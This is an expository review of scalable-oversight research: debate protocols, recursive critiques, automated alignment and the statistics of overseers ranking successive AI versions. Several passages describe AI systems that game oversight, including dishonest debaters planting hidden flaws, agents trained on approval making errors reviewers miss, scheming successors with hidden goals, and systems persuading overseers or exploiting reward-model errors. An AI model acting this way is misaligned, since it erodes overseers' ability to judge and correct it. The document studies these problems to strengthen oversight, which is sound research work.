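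Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They had more trouble with arguments about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, where they saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every node. To build such an argument, they write, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats the process. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false but plausible assumptions to support almost anything.

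If an argument with 81 leaves contains one hidden flaw, an honest critic can only say that each leaf has a 1-in-81 chance of being wrong. The judge then has to decide whether a leaf that is probably true is "certainly true" or "98.8% likely to be true". A dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano consider "probably unreasonable".

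They conclude that a long argument deserves trust only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when it has many flaws. If the conclusion fails only when at least 16 of the 81 leaves are wrong, checking 13 random leaves of a failed argument would find a wrong one at least 95% of the time. If one wrong leaf is enough to make the conclusion fail, the same detection rate requires 77 checks.

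### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the critic an easier job. One model, the *prover*, still splits a claim into parts, but the other, the *estimator*, only has to state how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that part further. A human judges the last claim. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error and loses points for naming the wrong direction.

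If one of 81 leaves has a hidden flaw, the estimator can give each leaf a 98.8% chance of being true. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is cannot gain on average by disputing that figure. The prover has to show that the estimates are wrong, so the estimator no longer has to find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that uses comparable computation and keeps the prover's average reward low. An honest prover can win against every estimator, but only if it can answer every subquestion its argument raises and the argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, if each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. This bound holds however the errors are correlated.

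The claim that most studies find a drug effective, for example, is stable when two-thirds of them do. Reversing the majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. For a claim that needs all of its parts to be true, ρ equals the number of parts.

The method takes a lot of computation when ρ is large. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), which is 1/243 for the tree with 81 leaves if every part must be true. The estimator has to keep its errors below that level, and the proven bound on its computation grows with the inverse square of that level, which contributes a factor of about 59,000. Checking all 81 leaves would take less computation. The bound also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*) for a claim with *q* parts, which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

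The protocol is therefore promising mainly for the robust arguments that Barnes and Christiano were already willing to trust, and it adds a way to judge them without a wide search. If the only available argument for a true claim is unstable, the prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true claims from false ones in such cases, and rejecting both is safer.

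The main theorem originally contained a mistake in the definition of stability, which three additional authors found and corrected for the July 2026 version. The theorem describes debaters who play nearly optimally, so experiments still have to show whether training produces such debaters. It also treats the final human judgment as the truth.

### Critiques of critiques

Another way to simplify a judgment is to have people evaluate someone else's evaluation. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered directly. Others read two answers with their reasoning and wrote a critique that ended in the critic's own answer, and still others did the same with two critiques. A critique of critiques uses the work of five people, so for comparison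 the last column shows the accuracy of a majority vote among five direct answers.

| Task | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among five direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 56% |
| School mathematics | 66% | 83% | 91% | 82% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 79% | 84% | 80% |
| Figure puzzles | 65% | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Civil-service exam | 70% | 84% | 86% | 84% |

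Accuracy rose at each level on every task, usually with less time per question. But most of the gain over a single answer came from using more people. In mathematics, the critique of critiques was 9 points more accurate than a vote that took the same effort. On the other tasks, it led by 2 to 5 points. Each of the 64 questions is worth 1.6 points, so the lead on the figure puzzles was a single question.

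Participants then judged the work of two Qwen models on harder mathematics and English questions. They got 34% to 44% right on their own and 53% to 69% right when judging the models' answers. Adding a third level of critique lowered their accuracy in three of four comparisons. At that level, they were at most 4 points more accurate than the model critiques they were reading, and in one case they were slightly less accurate.

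Wen and colleagues also had models do all the judging. On difficult questions, when two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, critiqued a pair of wrong answers, they found the right answer 14% and 1% of the time, respectively. At the third level, when both critiques they received were wrong, the rates were 3% and 1%. Further levels mostly repeated mistakes that the inputs shared.

People share mistakes too. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate where GPT-4 was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In another study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

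### Judgments that stay hard

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies these concerns to a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on making their successors safe. People and agents would combine the results into an estimate of the chance that the next agent is *scheming*, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

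They argue that after a question is split, some of its smallest parts, the leaves, are still matters of judgment, such as how much an experiment on a specially built test model reveals about the real agent. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Training makes the problem worse, because agents rewarded for human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. An overseer who is right about 99% of ordinary leaves could do much worse on leaves written by such an agent.

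Bowkis and colleagues grant that decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But that isn't enough when the conclusion needs every part to be right. Replacing a direct judgment that is right 60% of the time with 81 independent ones helps only if each is right more than about 99.4% of the time. A weighted average tolerates more error in each part, because independent errors partly cancel.

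The other part of the argument concerns correlated errors. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion holds if at least six are right.

| How the errors are related | Chance that the conclusion fails |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2% |
| One shared assumption causes them all | 10% |
| Worst possible pattern | 20% |

More papers based on the same assumption would not change the 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research, because agents share training data and often weights. Aksu finds the same limit for voting, where a thousand judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth no more than about ten independent ones.

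Correlation between errors can also make a conclusion more reliable. If a conclusion needs all ten papers to be right, independent errors would make it fail 65% of the time, while errors with a single shared cause would make it fail only 10% of the time. Correlation is most dangerous when the assessment relies on papers to back one another up, which is how researchers usually gain confidence from a large body of evidence.

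Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods don't combine correlated evidence satisfactorily. Prover-estimator debate addresses part of this objection. Its estimator assigns a joint probability to all the parts, so it can represent several papers failing together, and its stability condition allows for the worst pattern of failures. In the example above, ρ is 2, so the condition guarantees only that the conclusion fails no more than 20% of the time. This avoids the falsely reassuring figure of 0.2%, but a 20% risk of being wrong is far too high for deciding whether to deploy a powerful system. A smaller figure would require more reliable papers or good evidence that their errors are independent.

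Decomposition can help provide that evidence when people know what the papers have in common. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, the overseer can make the theory a separate question and judge it once. But an assumption that nobody has noticed will not appear in the tree.

The plan also forms a chain over time, since each generation of agents helps to assess the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies chains in which trusted models oversee stronger ones, which then become the trusted models for the next step. It calculates how many steps give the best chance of success. Smaller steps are easier to oversee, but each extra step adds another chance to fail. If one large step would succeed 60% of the time and two smaller ones 80% each, taking two gives a better overall chance, 64%. Four steps at 88% each would bring the chance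 back down to about 60%.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the number of correlated papers by having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative studies. A separate agent would test these studies by trying to predict the original papers' conclusions from them. People could check a small set more carefully, but the new studies would score better on the test if they preserved any mistake that the original papers share.

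## Overseers who can judge only nearby pairs

When each generation of an AI system helps to assess the next, an overseer mostly compares versions that are close to each other. Someone who has used last month's version and this month's can judge which is better and roughly by how much. Few people could do the same for two versions built years apart, which did different work for different users. Similar plans are also easier to compare. If two budgets differ in one line, everything else cancels out.

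If the overseer compares only neighbours, the comparison graph is a path, which produces more random error than any other pattern. If the overseer can also compare versions a few steps apart, the random error is much smaller, even with the same number of judgments.

### The window model

An overseer compares each of *n* items in a line with its *w* nearest neighbours on either side, once per pair. Each judgment has an independent log error with standard deviation *s*.

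The variance of the fitted log ratio between the two ends is their effective resistance times *s*². To find it, treat each comparison as a resistor of 1 ohm and send 1 amp from the first item to the last. Away from the ends, the voltage falls by the same amount, *g*, from each item to the next. A link between items *k* places apart therefore carries a current of *kg*. Now cut the line between two neighbouring items. Exactly *k* links of length *k* cross the cut, and together they carry *k*²*g*. The links of all lengths must carry 1 amp between them, so

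*g*(1² + 2² + … + *w*²) = 1.

The voltage between the ends is about *ng*, which gives

Var ≈ *ns*²/(1² + 2² + … + *w*²).

A longer link counts for more because it measures a larger difference with the same error. The table applies the formula to 100 items (99 steps from end to end) with *s* = 0.3. The last column shows the error if the overseer makes the same number of judgments but compares only neighbours.

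| Window, *w* | Judgments | Variance between ends | Typical factor of error | Factor if neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99*s*² | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 197 | 19.8*s*² | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 294 | 7.1*s*² | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 485 | 1.8*s*² | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 945 | 0.26*s*² | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The formula leaves out the ends of the line, where items have fewer neighbours. Including the ends raises the variance for a window of five to about 2.1*s*² and the factor from 1.50 to 1.54.

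The model also assumes that the overseer judges items five places apart as precisely as neighbours, which is doubtful. If the standard deviation of the error grew in proportion to the distance, a longer judgment would count only as much as one between neighbours, and widening the window would be no better than repeating judgments. Widening is better whenever the standard deviation grows more slowly than the distance. For example, a judgment across five places that is twice as noisy as one between neighbours counts as much as about six judgments between neighbours.

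### Votes on nearby pairs

Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, studies the same arrangement when judges say only which item is better. With one vote on every pair up to *r* places apart, the variance of a fitted difference is at most proportional to

*n*/*r*³ + 1/*r*,

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term corresponds to the window model, since the sum of squares from 1 to *r* is about *r*³/3. The second comes from the limited number of votes on each item, and it affects neighbours as much as distant items. Once *r* is larger than about √*n*, the second term dominates, and items at opposite ends are nearly as easy to compare as items side by side. For 100 items that means a window of roughly ten, and for 10,000 items a window of roughly a hundred.

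Items that vary in two ways need much smaller windows. Suppose plans differ in cost and location, and the overseer can compare plans that are close on both. The plans form a grid instead of a line, with many more routes between distant plans. Chen shows that a radius of about √(log *n*) is enough, which is about 3 for 10,000 plans.

These results limit only the ratio between items the overseer compares directly, so the whole line can span an enormous range. The proof for maximum likelihood needs many votes on each pair, but Chen gets similar precision from far fewer with a method that splits the items into overlapping groups, scores each group and joins the scores.

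### Bias along the line

Suppose the overseer likes novelty and overrates the newer version by 5% in every comparison. If the overseer compares only neighbours, the error compounds over 99 links and makes the last version look about 125 times (1.05⁹⁹) too valuable relative to the first. A window of five reduces this factor to about 3.7, because the overseer adds the same 5% whether the versions compared are five steps apart or one.

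A bias that grows with the distance between versions is worse. Suppose instead that each version writes more persuasively than the last, and the overseer mistakes each increase for 5% more value. A comparison between versions five places apart then has five times the log error of a comparison between neighbors, so the last version looks 125 times too valuable however wide the window is. The ratios agree around every loop, so a consistency check would not detect the bias.

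### Picking the winner

Choosing the item with the highest score creates a bias even if the individual scores are unbiased. If 100 items are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the winner is the item with the highest error. On average, that error is 2.5 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 0.3 in log value, the winner looks about 2.1 times as valuable as it is.

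Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. It is weaker when the items differ in quality, because part of the winner's lead then reflects true quality. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overestimate as √(1 − λ) times the overestimate for equally good items, where λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality. If λ is one-half, the best of 100 scores is too high by about 1.8 standard errors instead of 2.5.

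In a chain of neighbour comparisons, an error in one link shifts the estimated value of every item beyond it. If an overseer compared 100 equally good versions this way with *s* = 0.3, the winner would typically look about nine times as valuable as the average version. The winner would be among the first ten or last ten versions about 40% of the time, twice as often as by chance. The overseer could easily mistake the accumulated error for a steady trend.

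In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the winner's curse in AI systems that revise themselves. In each of up to 20 generations, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, tested them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang used 600 other questions to estimate each version's true accuracy.

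The first rewrite often helped because the starting instructions were only one sentence long. After that, 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements. When the model chose between versions using 16 questions, the final version's score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on the other 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

If each generation uses new test questions, a sequence of apparent improvements can make a system steadily worse. Suppose every proposed change lowers accuracy by one point, and the test of each change has a random error of one point. About 16% of the changes will look like improvements, with an average measured gain of about half a point. If those are adopted, then after 100 proposals the 16 apparent improvements will have measured gains totaling about 8 points, while accuracy will have fallen by 16.

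Reusing the questions prevents this accumulation. A version that won by luck keeps its lucky score, so the next version has to beat that score to replace it. The overstatements cancel along the chain, as errors in a judge's view of the middle items do, leaving only the errors in the first and last versions' scores. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 questions, the measured gains from changes made after an earlier selection exceeded the real gains by 5.2 points. The researchers' model predicted a gap of 9.7 points with new questions. A lucky version may also block real improvements, though the experiments didn't establish how often this happens.

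### Training against the score

The winner's curse grows only slowly as the set of options gets larger. The top-rated of 10,000 equally good items is overestimated by 3.9 standard errors, and the top-rated of a million by 4.9. Training can do more damage because it creates new answers instead of choosing from a fixed list. If the overseer overrates confident answers, training will make the answers more confident.

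*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that optimization can systematically exploit a model's errors even when the model fits its training data very well. Lambert's course slides on training with human feedback describe an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) that shows this. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human preferences and trained smaller models to imitate it. When they optimized answers against a smaller model, the scores it gave kept rising, but the scores from the large model levelled off and then fell.

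Testing the result on separate data doesn't always help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model fits its data accurately and the analysts keep separate data for evaluation. The model still recommends a treatment with no true benefit, which it predicts will achieve at least half of the best possible result. Its average error is small, but its error on that treatment is large. Similarly, if an overseer overrates confident answers, a second set of judgments from the same overseer would also rate those answers as better.

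### When the overseer's preferences change

Training can last for months, and an overseer's preferences may change during that time. Suppose version B of a system gives more detail than version A, and the overseer judges it 1.5 times as valuable. Later the overseer comes to prefer short answers. Version C removes the extra detail, which makes it identical to A, and the overseer judges it 1.5 times as valuable as B. Multiplying the two judgments gives C 2.25 times the value of A, even though they are the same. Both judgments were sincere, and an overseer who compares only successive versions would never notice the contradiction.

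Showing the overseer the contradiction and asking which preference is right works well for a stored list of ratios, because an analyst can replace the old answers and fit the values again. Correction is harder in training because the old answers have already changed the system. If the overseer decides that the later preference was right, the developer has to return to a saved copy and train again with corrected rewards. The developer must therefore keep saved copies and a record of every reward, and retraining a large model is expensive.

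Another response is to train with a method that tolerates inconsistent preferences. According to *Back to Blackwell* (2026), several research groups treat training as a zero-sum game in which two players propose answers and the overseer picks the winner. If the overseer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the best strategy is to give each answer a third of the time, since any fixed choice would lose to another. The method also avoids answers that some alternative reliably beats. But it treats the overseer's preferences as inconsistent and fixed, so it cannot determine whether an old preference or a new one should count.

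*Back to Blackwell* also describes merging several objectives into one score as a common cause of intransitive preferences. In the example, separate scores would show that B gained detail and lost brevity, and that C reversed both changes. The overseer would still have to decide how much each quality matters, but changing that decision would no longer look like progress.

Whether the later preference is an improvement depends on what caused it. An overseer who has learned that long answers hide mistakes has a good reason to want shorter ones. If the system persuaded the overseer to like whatever it does best, the earlier preference is probably a better guide. People's values may also be reliable only in familiar situations, much as an image classifier can fail on pictures unlike those it was trained on. Training a system to win approval could then lead it to produce persuasive arguments for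 bad conclusions, even if nobody intended that.

People can protect themselves to some extent by noticing that something feels wrong and thinking it through slowly. That often works against ordinary persuasion, but it is less clear that it would work against a system optimized to win approval. A developer could instead aim for what the overseer would want after careful reflection, away from the system's influence. This is a better target, but the main evidence for what the overseer would want is still the overseer's actual judgments.

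### Choosing the comparisons

An overseer with time for more judgments should usually compare items that are farther apart before repeating any comparisons. The argument for this is mathematical and depends on how fast the error grows with the distance between items. The overseer can estimate that growth by judging some pairs twice at each distance, preferably waiting long enough to forget the first answer.

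Adding a few comparisons across the whole line also helps, even if they are much less precise. Suppose an overseer can compare the first and last of 100 versions directly, but is typically off by a factor of 2.5. Adding this one judgment to a chain of neighbour comparisons reduces the typical error between the ends from a factor of 20 to 2.4. With a window of five, the random error is already small, so a long comparison is mainly useful for finding bias.

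In the example of increasingly persuasive versions, comparisons within the window rated the last version 125 times too high. The same overseer would make the same mistake in a direct comparison, so a useful check needs different evidence, such as how many users' problems each version solved. Even a check that is off by a factor of 2.5 would clearly conflict with that estimate. The overseer should then look for the cause of the conflict rather than average the two results. Least squares, adjusted for the check's larger random error, would give the check less than a fifth of the weight, and the combined estimate would still be about 50 times too high.

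The overseer can decide where to add comparisons after seeing the first results. Yang and Ma prove that their limit on random error still applies if someone chooses extra pairs this way, even to spoil the ranking, and that extra comparisons never weaken the limit. The proof does not cover cases where someone discards unwelcome answers.

### Reference items and independent judges

Test items kept out of the selection process can be used to compare the first version directly with the latest. Hu and Tang found that scoring both versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain. A single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, so a reported gain of 5 points could easily appear when there was no real improvement.

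Better measurement didn't reliably produce better systems. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a change, including one that used half of the questions to choose a version and the other half to confirm it. Over whole runs, none of these rules beat keeping whichever version scored higher. Using more questions for selection led to larger real gains on a question-classification task, but not on school mathematics.

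Reference items can also reveal changes in the overseer. In the example with A, B and C, the overseer first judged B to be 1.5 times as valuable as A and would later judge A to be 1.5 times as valuable as B. With *s* = 0.3, the difference between the two answers is 1.9 times its standard deviation, which is suggestive but could be noise. If four independent pairs changed that much in the same direction, the average change would be 3.8 times its standard deviation, and noise would be unlikely to explain it.

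Keeping several reference items is safer than keeping one, because the overseer may change their mind about any one of them. If the foundation measured every project's value against that of libraries and its officer lost interest in libraries, all the other projects would seem to have improved. The references must also stay out of training, or the system will learn to do well on those items specifically.

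Several judges help only to the extent that their errors differ. If the biases of *k* judges have a correlation of ρ, Arbuzov calculates that averaging reduces those biases as much as

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 count as 1.1, while three judges with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1. Averaging the twelve also cuts their independent noise to 29% of one judge's, so their verdict looks much more precise although it is almost as biased as before.

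Correlated errors are a serious problem for panels of AI judges, which may share training data and weights, like the research agents Bowkis and colleagues discuss. A developer could measure how much the judges' errors correlate on reference items with known answers, then add the judge whose mistakes overlap least with the others', even if that judge is slightly less accurate on its own.

### Reporting uncertain ranks

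A list from 1 to 100 looks equally precise however the overseer made it. Suppose the true values are evenly spaced on a log scale and span a factor of 1,000, so each item is worth about 7% more than the one before. With *s* = 0.3 and neighbour comparisons only, two items have to be about 71 places apart before their estimated difference is likely to exceed the 95% margin of error. With a window of five, they have to be only four places apart in the middle of the list. Reporting an interval with each rank would show this difference.

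Real rankings can be very uncertain near a cutoff. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same submissions. Arbuzov reports that about half the papers one committee accepted were not accepted by the other (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). An interval around each paper's rank would have shown that many of these decisions were close.

The top item needs a further correction, because an ordinary interval around its score is centred too high. The usual method is *shrinkage*, which moves each score towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy the scores are. In one check with 16 questions, Hu and Tang found that, averaged over many generations, the winners' measured leads over their generation's average were 5.0 points too large before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of the truth afterwards. In any single run, however, the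 estimate of how much to shrink was imprecise. Shrinkage corrects only for random error, so an interval around the corrected score would still not account for any bias the judges share.
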